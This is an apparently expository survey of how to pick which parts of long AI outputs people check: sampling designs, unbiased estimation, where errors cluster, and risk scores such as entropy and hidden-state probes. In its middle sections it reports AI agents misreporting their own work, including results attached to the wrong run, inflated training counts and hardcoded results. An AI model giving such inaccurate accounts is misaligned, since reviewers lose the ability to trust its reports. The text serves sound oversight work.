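# Choosing which parts of a long AI output people should check: stratified, risk-weighted and importance-weighted selection

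## Why only some segments are checked, and what the checks are for

Risk-based checking is a way to decide which parts of a long AI output people should check. In minutes, a language model can produce a market study, a mathematical derivation or a log of its own actions on a computer, with hundreds of separate statements or steps. The people who want to rely on the output can usually check only a fraction of it. They first split it into segments, each a single claim, sentence or step. Before anyone checks them, a program gives each segment a risk score, an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. The remaining task is to choose which segments to check and work out what the results imply about the rest. Survey statisticians, tax authorities and financial auditors faced versions of this problem long before language models existed, and they developed much of the theory.

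Checking everything would take too much expert time. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD students to verify AI-written research reports in the students' own specialties. One report could contain hundreds of verifiable statements, and a single hard one could take hours to settle because the evidence was scattered across technical papers. The team therefore drew 40 claims per report, favouring important and suspicious ones, but the annotation still took more than 400 expert-hours over several rounds. Annotators also tired during a pilot, concentrating well on the first several claims and doing worse later in the session. Unassisted experts correctly judged only 60.8% of hidden test claims with known answers, most of which the researchers had deliberately falsified.

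Errors are common enough to be worth looking for. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, evaluators could not verify about 10–20% of claims against the sources the reports cited. An unverifiable claim may still be true. One report gave the correct price for a corporate acquisition but cited a web address that had never existed.

A risk score costs little compared with human checking. It may come from a second model that grades each segment, from disagreement among several models, or from a simple measure such as how rare the words in a source text are. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a typical setting, in which several cheap language-model judges, which may be biased, grade every item and people label only as many as the budget allows.

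### Three purposes

Which segments to check depends on what the checks are for. People may want to find and fix errors, estimate what share of the output is wrong, or produce feedback that a model can learn from.

*Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) formalizes the difference between finding targets and estimating how many there are. In active search, the value of a set of checks is the number of targets found, so the best choice for the last check is the item most likely to be a target. In active surveying, the aim is to be as certain as possible about how many targets the whole pool contains, so the best last check is the one expected to remove the most uncertainty about that total. The two rules can pick different items. If segments go wrong independently of one another, checking a segment whose chance of being wrong is p removes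 p(1 − p) from the variance of the total. That is 0.25 for a claim with even odds and less than 0.05 for a claim that is 95% likely to be wrong. Checking the second claim will probably find an error, but it adds little to the estimate of the total because the result is almost known beforehand.

The obvious rule for finding errors is top-risk selection, which means checking only the segments with the highest risk scores. The reviewer often sees each one as a flagged segment, marked as possibly wrong. This rule does not always find the most errors. Suppose two claims rest on the same source and are either both wrong, with probability 0.30, or both right, while an unrelated claim is wrong with probability 0.35. If the reviewer can make two checks, starting with the unrelated claim because it is the most likely to be wrong finds 0.65 errors on average. Starting with one of the linked claims,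 then checking the other if the first is wrong and the unrelated claim if it is right, finds about 0.85. Garnett and colleagues prove that the advantage of looking further ahead can be arbitrarily large.

A reviewer who finds an error may not be able to fix it. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing 144 answers to review from a set of 720, half of them wrong. One ranked answers by risk alone, and the other by risk multiplied by estimates of how repairable and how serious each error was. Both left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, the minimum possible with 144 reviews and 360 wrong answers. But ranking by risk alone caught about 43 errors that could be corrected mechanically from the evidence, while the other ranking caught about 102. The researchers planted the errors themselves and used fixed rules to decide which were repairable,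 so the size of the gain may not carry over to real reviewers. In a breakdown by error type, the second ranking also selected none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding, because the evidence seldom points to a single correction for those.

Checks used for training need yet another selection rule. In active learning, which studies how to choose examples for a model to learn from, one of the simplest rules is to request labels where the current model's prediction is closest to 50/50. A claim with a risk of 95% would be first in the queue for repair but far down this one. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) found in *Active Testing* that good rules for choosing test examples differ from good rules for choosing training examples, and they consider the bias from selective choice far more harmful in testing than in training.

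*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US Internal Revenue Service pursues all three purposes through two separate kinds of audit. Operational audits are meant to recover unpaid tax, so they go mainly to returns with high risk scores. The agency also draws a stratified random sample of roughly 15,000 returns a year and examines them almost line by line. It uses this sample, and not the operational audits, to estimate the tax gap (the total that people owe and do not pay) and to train its risk model. This arrangement is expensive, and critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers. But when Henderson and colleagues used past audits to simulate a system that merged the two kinds, choosing the returns with the highest predicted yield was good at finding money but produced substantially biased estimates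 of overall non-compliance.

### A report of 1,000 claims and a budget of 100 checks

In this example, an AI-written report contains 1,000 claims, and a reviewer has time to check 100. A risk score sorts the claims into three strata, which are groups that the sampling plan treats alike. The reviewer knows how many claims are in each stratum but not how many are wrong. The example also assumes that every check gives the right verdict, which is optimistic given what Huang and colleagues found.

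| Stratum | Claims | Share wrong | Wrong claims | Errors found, uniform checking (average) | Errors found, top-risk selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 100 | 40% | 40 | 4.0 | 40 |
| Medium risk | 300 | 10% | 30 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Low risk | 600 | 2% | 12 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Whole report | 1,000 | 8.2% | 82 | 8.2 | 40 |

Uniform random checking ignores the risk score and gives every claim the same one-in-ten chance of being checked. On average, 10 of the checks land in the high-risk stratum, 30 in the medium and 60 in the low. The reviewer finds about 8 errors and leaves about 74 in the report, so this method does little to clean it up. But it gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate, meaning that if the reviewer repeated the process many times with fresh random draws, the share of errors among the checked claims would average 8.2%, the true figure.

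A single draw can still give an estimate far from the true rate. Variance measures how widely estimates scatter across repetitions, as the average squared distance from their mean. The standard error is its square root, which expresses the scatter in percentage points. For uniform checking, it is √(0.082 × 0.918 / 100), or about 2.7 points. The finite-population correction, which accounts for the 100 checks covering a tenth of the report, lowers this to 2.6. Most draws would land within two standard errors of the truth, between about 3% and 14%. That is a wide range for somebody deciding whether to publish, and halving it would take about 400 checks. Kossen and colleagues treat uniform sampling as the baseline because it is unbiased but can have high variance when labels are few. A hundred checks is still a realistic number. For *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of AI-written expert reports, two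 evaluators independently checked 100 randomly selected claims.

Top-risk selection uses all 100 checks on the high-risk stratum and finds 40 errors, nearly five times as many as uniform checking. Correcting them lowers the report's error rate from 8.2% to 4.2%, compared with 7.4% after uniform checking. Top-risk selection is therefore the better choice when the only goal is to improve the report. It leaves 42 errors, 30 in the medium stratum and 12 in the low. Those 12 are confident errors, meaning wrong segments with low risk scores.

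Of the checked claims, 40% were wrong. This is almost five times the rate among all the claims, so reporting it as the overall error rate would be a mistake. Repeating the selection would not reveal this, because the same scores pick the same 100 claims every time. The estimate therefore has no variance but a bias of 31.8 percentage points. An analyst who used the usual formula for a random sample would get a standard error of about 5 points and an interval from 30% to 50%, far above the true value.

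The 100 verdicts show that 40 claims are wrong and 60 are right. Nobody has checked the other 900, so the report's error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 94%. A reader may well believe that it is near the bottom of that range, because the risk score rated the unchecked claims as safer, but that belief depends on the score, which no check has tested below the cut-off. The reviewer would have got exactly the same results whether the other 900 claims contained no errors or 400.

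Under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 500* (2025), the British standard on audit evidence, financial auditors may select items that are suspicious or "particularly risk-prone". This is often efficient, but the results "cannot be projected to the entire population". The standard reserves such projections for audit sampling, which the Australian standard-setter AUASB defines as a procedure in which all units have a chance of selection.

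The error rate measured in real AI output also depends on which parts are checked. Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, had three models translate passages of Pali, the classical language of Theravada Buddhism, and ranked the 46,479 translations by a rough risk score. A panel of three language models then judged 3,000 of them, 500 from each of six risk strata. The panel found errors in 49.6% of the translations from the riskiest stratum and in 18.1% of the whole sample, which deliberately over-represented risky items. After weighting each stratum by its true size, Metzger estimated an error rate of 12.2% for the full collection. Models rather than people judged the translations, but the three rates differ only because they include the strata in different proportions. About 250 of the 500 translations judged from the riskiest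 stratum had errors, compared with an estimated 5,700 in the full collection.

### Designs between the two

A reviewer can use the risk score without selecting only the riskiest segments. To do this, the reviewer sets each segment's inclusion probability, which is the chance, known and set in advance, that the segment is selected for checking. In the example, uniform checking gives every claim a probability of 0.1, while top-risk selection gives the 100 riskiest claims a probability of 1 and the rest 0. No later calculation can recover information about segments whose probability was 0. Segments can be excluded this way unintentionally. The quotas that Huang and colleagues give as an illustration assign no checks to claims of the lowest importance, so a sample drawn that way supports no conclusion about them. A uniform floor prevents this by giving every segment a minimum inclusion probability,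 whatever its risk score.

If every segment's chance of being checked is known and above zero, weighting can correct the average for unequal chances. The standard method is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, introduced in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952). It weights each checked segment by one divided by its inclusion probability, so a claim with a one-in-twenty chance of selection counts as twenty claims, and a claim certain to be checked counts as one. When the chances are equal, so are the weights, and the estimator reduces to the ordinary sample average, as the textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* shows.

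The reviewer still has to decide how much the chances of being checked should differ between segments. Neyman allocation divides the checks among strata in proportion to the size of each stratum times the spread of outcomes within it. A stratum gets more checks if it is large, or if right and wrong claims are evenly mixed within it, because each verdict is then harder to predict.

Automatic predictions can also be used in the estimate itself. A prediction-corrected estimator starts from the predictions for all segments and corrects them with weighted human checks. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) builds on this idea. It directs human checks to items where a model is uncertain, relies on the model's predictions elsewhere, and still gives valid confidence intervals. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) applies a similar correction to model testing. Directed checks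 give narrower intervals than the same number of uniform checks if the model's uncertainty matches its actual mistakes, but the estimates can become very noisy if it does not. This weakness prompted *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025).

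## Which claims and which parts of an output are most often wrong

A plan to check some segments more often than others relies on a guess about where the errors are. The kind of claim a segment makes and its position in the output are two clues that are very easy to collect. Researchers have measured error rates by both, but their definitions of an error differ. Most check whether a particular source supports a claim rather than whether the claim is true.

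For *FActScore*, an early model for this work, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split biographies written by language models into short single facts, and people checked each one against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported only 58% of the facts from the ChatGPT of the time. Errors were more common in biographies of obscure people and among facts that came later in the text. These two findings are hard to separate. A biography usually opens with nationality and profession, which are easy to get right, and moves on to details that few sources mention, so a late fact may be wrong because it is obscure rather than because it comes late.

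### Numbers from the wrong experiment

AI agents, programs in which a language model runs code and uses other tools over many steps, can now carry out experiments and write them up as papers. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond fabrication* that most unsupported numbers in such papers were real results attached to the wrong experiment, rather than numbers the agent had invented.

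They worked with *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to fifteen recent scientific papers. The benchmark's makers published every file the agents had produced, so a person could try to trace each reported number to the run behind it. One member of the team did this for 256 numbers from 18 papers. A second member independently labelled 48 of them, and the two agreed on 45, after the first had revised four labels that broke the team's written rules. Of the 256 numbers, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Of the remaining 211 claims, 158 were traceable and 53 were not. For 47 of those 53, the number existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The other 6 appeared nowhere in the files, but they were not necessarily invented, because an agent may compute a value and never save it.

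The raw share, 47 out of 53 (89%), slightly overstates the pattern because the team deliberately oversampled numbers that an automatic checker had approved. Horvitz–Thompson weights correct for this and lower the share to 81%. With the same kind of weighting, the study's results imply that between a quarter and a third of all the numbers lacked proper support.

The mix-ups followed a few patterns. One paper gave 0.045 as the error of its proposed method, but in the files this was the standard deviation from a different run. Another reported the baseline's score as the proposed method's. Some papers presented the result of a single run as the average of several. In one case, the only match for a reported "multiplier" of 1.57 was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

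The obvious automatic test, searching the agent's files for the reported value, accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers because the files contain so many values that almost anything matches. When the team added 7 to the last digit of reported numbers to make them certainly wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched something. A reviewer therefore has to trace a number to the run that produced it, which takes longer than finding the number in the files.

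Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the result files. It certifies the number only if the overlap is high enough and no slightly altered value scores as high. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were traceable. But most of the numbers it did not certify were traceable too, 57% in the held-out test sample and 72% in the development sample. An uncertified number is therefore worth checking, but it may still be traceable. The team also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence as the human annotators. It accepted nearly all the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source.

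Descriptions of method may be at least as risky as numbers. The benchmark's official judge, the language model GPT-6 Astra, checked each paper against yes-or-no integrity criteria. Papers failed 52% of the checks on whether they matched the code, compared with 38% of the checks on whether numbers were traceable. They failed about 1% of the checks for overt cheating, such as typing results directly into the code. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten repetitions where the agent had run nine. These percentages depend on the judge. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the papers, it passed 12 on integrity, twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had.

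Less prominent numbers may also be wrong more often. The judge applied only two or three traceability criteria per paper, so it looked at a few headline values. Papers by the Opus 5.5 agent failed just 14% of these criteria, but the automatic checker could certify only 14% of all the numbers in them. Papers by the GPT-5.6 Sol agent failed 8% of the criteria, and the checker certified 63% of their numbers. One explanation is that Opus 5.5 reported its main results accurately and the rest carelessly. The team treats this as a hypothesis because nobody has labelled a large enough sample of that agent's numbers. If it is right, a reviewer who checks only the figures in the abstract will overestimate the paper's accuracy.

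### Citations and claims that combine sources

Citations fail in a similar way. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) gave agents unsolved biomedical research questions and examined the papers they cited. Only 0.7% of the 4,863 citations did not lead to a real paper. Of the rest, 15.9% led to a paper that did not support the claim. For example, one answer said that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective, which is roughly correct, but cited an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

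If that rate applies to all the citations, a program that tests whether links work would catch about 34 bad citations and miss about 770. The 770 is uncertain because a language model judged which papers supported which claims. The rate was 10.6% with a judge from a different model family, which would mean about 510 missed citations. Medical experts have not yet confirmed either figure. With both judges, unsupported claims far outnumber dead links, so a reviewer has to open the cited paper.

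More elaborate systems have more points where errors can enter. In a deep research system, which searches the web and writes a long report with citations, several agents usually divide the work. Searchers condense what they find, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source deep research systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. For each of 20 research tasks, they sampled up to 10 sentences per agent.

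The language model GPT-5 mini compared every sampled sentence with the material that its agent had received, and labeled the sentence a hallucination if the material did not fully support it. A supported sentence could still fail if it relied on material that had no citation, had no citation itself, or cited too few of the sources it drew on. Graduate students classified 50 sentences by the same scheme, and their final labels matched the model's on 76%, so the error rates below are approximate.

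| Agent's task | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying passages from one document | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarising one document | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summarising all documents found by a search | 62.0% | – | – |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Writing a chapter of the report | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assembling the final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that handled one document at a time made far fewer mistakes than most of those that combined several, so a risk score could include whether a sentence draws on one source or many. But some of the gap between tasks may come from the language models. The systems assign different models to different tasks, and Hirsch and colleagues did not test the same model in every role. For example, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit summarise single documents in much the same way, but TrajectoryKit's smaller model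 made mistakes about sixteen times as often.

An experiment on AI-Q gives some evidence that combining sources introduces errors. Replacing the researchers' notes with passages copied from the sources raised the share of sentences supported by their citations from 64.5% to 69.7%. However, a one-line instruction not to use information without citations raised it almost as much, so the experiment does not show that combining sources is the main cause.

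Most errors in a finished report can come from a stage with a relatively low error rate. AI-Q's researcher agents made mistakes in 70.8% of their sentences and its orchestrator in 30.9%, yet 84.7% of the errors in the final reports were traced to the orchestrator. Much of what the researcher agents write never reaches the report. The tracing method also increases the orchestrator's share, because it works backwards from the final report and stops at the first agent it finds that made a mistake. A sentence that went wrong twice therefore counts only against the later agent.

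The mix of these errors differs between systems. In AI-Q, about 31% of the errors in the final reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation problems, where the claim itself may be sound. In TrajectoryKit, 95% were hallucinations, and the system repeatedly attached invented, precise statistics to sources that did not contain them. By contrast, Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that most unsupported numbers were real. Their study and TrajectoryKit's cover different tasks, but both concern numbers in AI-written research, and a reviewer would need to look for different problems in each.

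Mistakes in reasoning are harder to spot than bad citations. Huang and colleagues sorted the errors in AI-written research reports by the stage of research at which they arise. Collection errors include invented references and findings credited to the wrong paper. Analysis errors are misreadings of the evidence. For example, one report linked positive emotions such as hope to higher engagement among language learners, citing a correlation of 0.798. The correlation was real, but the study had combined positive and negative emotions into a single measure. In a generalization error, a report extends a finding beyond the conditions in which it holds, for example by applying a global trend to a region that nobody studied.

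In the team's test set, 27.0% of claims were unsupported, excluding the errors the team had planted. The rate across whole reports is probably lower, because suspicious claims were over-represented in the sample.

### Early and late parts of an output

Some direct evidence suggests that errors are more common towards the end of a long output. In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to summarise long documents. They split each summary sentence into single facts and used a smaller model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, to score how well the source supported each fact. They then divided each summary into five equal-length parts and averaged the scores within each part.

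For two of the models, the team reports scores for long summaries of Wikipedia texts at eight input lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The first two rows below are averages of these scores. The other rows come from a separate comparison, at 7,000 tokens, of different ways to produce the summary.

| Model and method | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
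|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, eight lengths | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B, eight lengths | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 7,000 tokens | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Same, summarising in pieces and merging | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Version of Llama trained for long outputs | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Same as third row, with decoding tied more closely to the source | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

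Llama's score falls steadily and is lowest in the last fifth at almost every input length. Mistral's hardly changes. It is often lowest at the start, although at two of the eight lengths the last fifth is about 5 points below the average of the other fifths. The scores of the other two models, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini, decline as Llama's does. Llama's score also tends to fall in summaries of scientific papers and government reports, most strongly in the longest summaries.

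These scores are better suited to comparing one part of a summary with another, because they are not error rates. A score of 0.62 does not mean that 38% of the facts are wrong. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 grade Llama's long summaries, it rated them between 79% and 87% faithful overall. No human readers checked the summaries to confirm the decline.

In human-written summaries of news articles, the team found that the score dipped in the middle and then recovered, which suggests that not all summaries drift from their source towards the end. The drift may instead be due to attention, the weights that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. By the end of a summary, Llama's attention had shifted from the source towards text it had already generated, while Mistral's had not. This fits the difference between the two models, but a correlation across two models is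 weak evidence of a cause.

The pattern also depends on how a model produces its output (lower rows of the table). Having Llama summarise a document in pieces and merge the results removed most of the drop at the end. In the version trained for long outputs, the fourth fifth was the weakest. Tying the decoding more closely to the source raised the score everywhere except in the last fifth, widening the gap between it and the rest. A developer could change any of these without telling the people who check the output.

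Even a real decline may be too weak to help a reviewer much. Suppose the 82 errors in the report of 1,000 claims are spread over it in proportion to how far Llama's average scores fall short of 1. A reviewer who checks 100 random claims from the last fifth would find about 10 errors on average, compared with 8.2 for a random draw from the whole report. If the errors followed Mistral's profile, the last fifth would yield 8.4 and the first fifth 9.6. Top-risk selection finds 40. Position may still be useful as one input to a risk score, but it is a poor substitute for the score.

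Research on models that describe images suggests why late segments might be worse. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, had three such models describe 500 photographs and found that invented objects, those not in the picture, clustered towards the end of the responses. In separate tests, the researchers left the models less to describe, either by cropping each photograph to about a third of its area or by putting two sentences describing the picture into the prompt and asking for other details. Both changes moved the invented objects earlier in the response, and each further sentence of description in the prompt moved them earlier still.

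Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model first describes what it can recognise and then, when little is left, fills out the response with plausible guesses. They do not consider length the underlying cause. Cropping the picture, or describing part of it in advance, makes the guessing start earlier. If written reports work the same way, errors should be most common where the system has little evidence. That could be the end of one report, or the start of another if the system found few sources to begin with. Nobody has yet tested this on research reports.

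In the same study, models often repeated invented objects across prompts, which is a reason not to rely on repetition as a test of truth. Each model received five different prompts for every photograph. About 70% of all mentions of invented objects were of objects that appeared under more than one prompt.

### Why a pattern may not carry over

The evidence on position is especially limited because it comes from older, mostly small models. All seven models in the two studies date from 2024 or earlier, and most have around 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by 2026 standards. A summary of one document is also much simpler than a research report built from dozens of sources. These results don't rule out that errors concentrate near the end of current systems' outputs, but they give little reason to expect it.

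Error patterns by claim type come from newer systems but vary just as much. In the benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues analysed, the GPT-6 Astra agent never failed the criteria on whether a paper matched its code. GPT-5.6 Sol failed them 16% of the time, Opus 5.5 28%, and the other six agents between 56% and 84%. All nine worked on the same fifteen problems. A risk score that rates every description of method as high-risk would suit those six agents but waste checks on GPT-6 Astra's papers. However, GPT-6 Astra's papers were judged by the same model, so its zero failure rate calls for some caution.

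The rate of invented citations also varies by subject. Jeong found almost none in the biomedical answers he examined, but he cites a study of mathematical writing, *ResearchMath*, in which nearly 54% of references were invented. The biomedical agents in his benchmark could search databases of real papers, which may partly explain the difference. A quick test for broken links would catch almost nothing in the biomedical answers but many invented references in the mathematical ones.

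A feature can be associated with errors without causing them. In the *Into the Unknown* benchmark, the median run lasted 2.3 hours for papers that passed the integrity checks and 9.2 hours for those that failed. But the effect of run time disappeared once Alfaqeeh and colleagues accounted for which agent wrote each paper and which problem it worked on, because the less reliable agents tended to take longer. Run time could still help a reviewer who does not know which agent wrote a paper, but it would not help in choosing which papers by the same agent to check.

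In long derivations and logs of an agent's actions, one wrong step can spoil every step that depends on it. If a derivation goes wrong at step 12 of 40 and a reviewer marks every later result as wrong, errors will appear to pile up at the end even though only one step was at fault. Hirsch and colleagues avoid this by judging each agent only against the material it received, so an agent that faithfully passes on an earlier mistake is not blamed for it. Reviewers should count errors this way, step by step, to find where a derivation breaks, but should include inherited errors to find how much of the output is usable. The part of the output with the most errors can differ sharply between the two counts.

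## Giving each segment a risk score and testing the score

Claim type and position roughly indicate where errors may be, but they cannot distinguish a wrong claim from a correct one beside it. Most risk scores therefore add signals from a language model. The designer splits the output into segments, computes one or more signals for each, and combines them into a single number. Finally, the designer calibrates that number, adjusting it to match the error rates that people find in a small random sample.

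### Splitting the output

The size of a segment changes the error rate, so readers need to know what the segments were to interpret it. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) used ordinary software to split answers from five language models into sentences, and a language model to extract single claims, about five per sentence. In biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences were, because one wrong detail can make a whole sentence incorrect.

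Risk scores usually work better on single claims because errors are easier to detect in them, but extracting the claims takes an extra step, and each one has to make sense on its own. In *SpanUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) instructed their language model to replace references such as "he" with the names they stand for, and to record where in the text each claim came from.

### Testing the ranking

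The usual test of a risk score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong segment has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.5 if the score is unrelated to errors and 1 if every wrong segment scores higher than every right one.

The report of 1,000 claims has 82 wrong claims and 918 right ones, which makes 75,276 pairs of one wrong claim and one right claim. If all claims in a stratum share one score, the wrong claim scores higher in 51,960 pairs and ties in 17,556. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (51,960 + 8,778) / 75,276, or 0.81.

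### Token probabilities

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability across the possible tokens, and a simple risk score averages the entropy over the tokens in a segment. This takes almost no extra computation because the model already calculates the probabilities, although providers do not always release them.

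Entropy reflects uncertainty about wording as well as facts. It can be high for a correct claim that the model could phrase in several ways, and low for a false claim made in very predictable words. Names and dates can also be improbable even when they are correct. Zhang and colleagues give the example "born in 1879 in Ulm", which is true of Albert Einstein.

Wording affects token entropy less in short answers, which contain little besides the fact. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), token entropy had an AUROC of 0.84 on Llama 3.3 70B's short trivia answers but 0.71 on its long answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.94 and 0.74.

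### Agreement across repeated samples

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, ignoring differences in wording. Suppose we ask a model ten times which year Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics. A second model groups answers that imply each other, so "1903" and "she won it in 1903" fall into one group. If seven answers give 1903, two give 1911 and one gives 1901, the semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. If all ten answers agree, it is zero.

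*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared semantic entropy with token entropy on short answers by three older models. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77, depending on the model, while token entropy adjusted for length averaged 0.62 to 0.66. Semantic entropy did not have this advantage on the long answers that Obeso and colleagues tested, where both kinds scored between 0.71 and 0.74.

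Semantic entropy has two weaknesses as a score for claims. It scores the question rather than the claim, so a report that dates Curie's prize to 1903 gets the same value as one that dates it to 1901. It also needs a question for every claim, and a good question is hard to write for many claims. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of a claim that the comedian Katherine Ryan was an actor. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, so varied answers don't necessarily indicate an error, while "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" gives the answer away. Methods that turned claims into questions never exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 in their tests.

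A simpler method worked better. A small model estimates the probability that each sampled answer implies the claim, and the average of these probabilities is the claim's support. In the Curie example, support would be about 70% for 1903 and 10% for 1901. The risk score is one minus the support. This method had the best AUROC in three of ten combinations of model and question set, and came within 0.01 of the best in the other seven. Using more than five samples barely improved the results.

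For an answer with 25 claims, drawing ten samples takes 11 extra model calls, including one to extract the claims, and 250 comparisons. Turning each claim into one question and sampling six answers to it takes 176 calls, though most are short. Sampling a research report takes much more computation. Even with five samples, the system would have to generate the 1,000-claim report five more times, and the small model would have to make 5,000 comparisons.

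The simple method may also mark correct claims in a research report as poorly supported, because it treats a sample that never mentions a claim as a lack of support. Two runs of a research agent may read different papers and report different details, all of them correct. Counting such samples did help in the tests by Bouchard and colleagues, where a variant that left out neutral samples did worse in all ten combinations. Comparing samples also cannot reveal an error that the model repeats in every one.

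### Probes on hidden states

Hidden states are the internal numbers, often thousands per token, from which a language model computes its next token. A probe is a small classifier that takes them as input. The simplest kind computes σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of a token's hidden values, w and b are learned weights, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

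To train such a probe, Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label each name, date, citation or similar entity in long answers as supported or not. The probe scored every token, and each entity took the highest score among its tokens. For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC was 0.87. A version that also trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the language model, reached 0.90.

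An AUROC of 0.90 still leaves many false alarms. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported entities, the better probe caught 72% of the unsupported ones. At those rates, in the report of 1,000 claims, it would flag about 59 of the 82 wrong claims and 92 of the 918 correct ones, so most of the flagged claims would be correct.

These probes detect invented entities, so they may miss false links between real ones, such as the real numbers attached to the wrong experiment that were so common in AI-written papers. Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. Probes usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 when they were applied to text from another model, so a reviewer who cannot see a commercial model's hidden states could run its output through an open model and probe the open model's hidden states instead.

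SpanUQ aims to predict how often repeated samples would contradict each claim in an answer, without generating those samples for each new answer. For each of 20,000 prompts, Zhang and colleagues generated one main answer and 20 samples. Claude Opus 4.6 split the main answer into claims and judged whether each sample supported, contradicted or didn't address each claim. A claim's label is the share of contradictions among the samples that either supported or contradicted it. If nine samples support a claim, six contradict it and five don't address it, the label is 6/15, or 0.4. The team then trained a probe to find the claims in the main answer and predict their labels, using only the hidden states for that answer.

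Once trained, the probe adds less than 3% to the language model's running time. Its AUROC was between 0.908 and 0.944 for five models, but this measures how well it predicts disagreement among samples, because a claim counted as wrong if its label was at least 0.5. Five people therefore also checked 2,000 random claims against outside sources and found 18.6% wrong. Without the fifth of claims that scored highest, the error rate was 10.5%, so that fifth contained about 55% of the errors. By the same calculation, the top fifth by token entropy contained 35%, and a random fifth would contain 20%.

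The SpanUQ probe can mark at most 32 claims per answer, and even the longest type of answer in its training data averaged 349 words. A long report would have to be split into pieces for the probe, which could then miss errors that depend on distant parts of the text.

### Verifiers and simple features

A verifier is a model that judges whether a claim is right. The simplest option is to ask the model that wrote the text, but this works badly. In the same study, Qwen3 14B answered "True" for 93.8% of the claims in its own output, and the resulting score had an AUROC of 0.53.

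A second model with access to evidence does better. Obeso and colleagues tested their labelling system, essentially a verifier with web search, on Wikipedia passages with 904 planted errors. It caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Such checking is slow because one sentence can contain tens of claims, and each may need several searches and model calls. A model with access to evidence can also still be wrong. In the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted many numbers from the wrong source.

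If a verifier returns only yes or no, the score has two values and can form only two strata. Asking the verifier for a probability, or averaging several verdicts, gives a finer scale.

A risk score can include simple features that take almost no effort to compute, such as claim type, position and how well known the subject is. In the training biographies for SpanUQ, the average label was 0.48 for people with fewer than 10,000 monthly Wikipedia page views and 0.16 for those with more than 100,000.

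The table compares the signals on long answers. The ranges cover different models and, for agreement, two question sets. AUROCs are comparable only between rows with the same definition of a wrong segment.

| Signal | Input | Extra cost per output | AUROC | What counts as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Token probabilities | Almost none | 0.71–0.74 | No support found on the web |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated samples | Several more samples | 0.71–0.72 | No support found on the web |
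| Linear probe | Hidden states | Almost none after training | 0.85–0.87 | No support found on the web |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | Hidden states | Little after training | 0.89–0.90 | No support found on the web |
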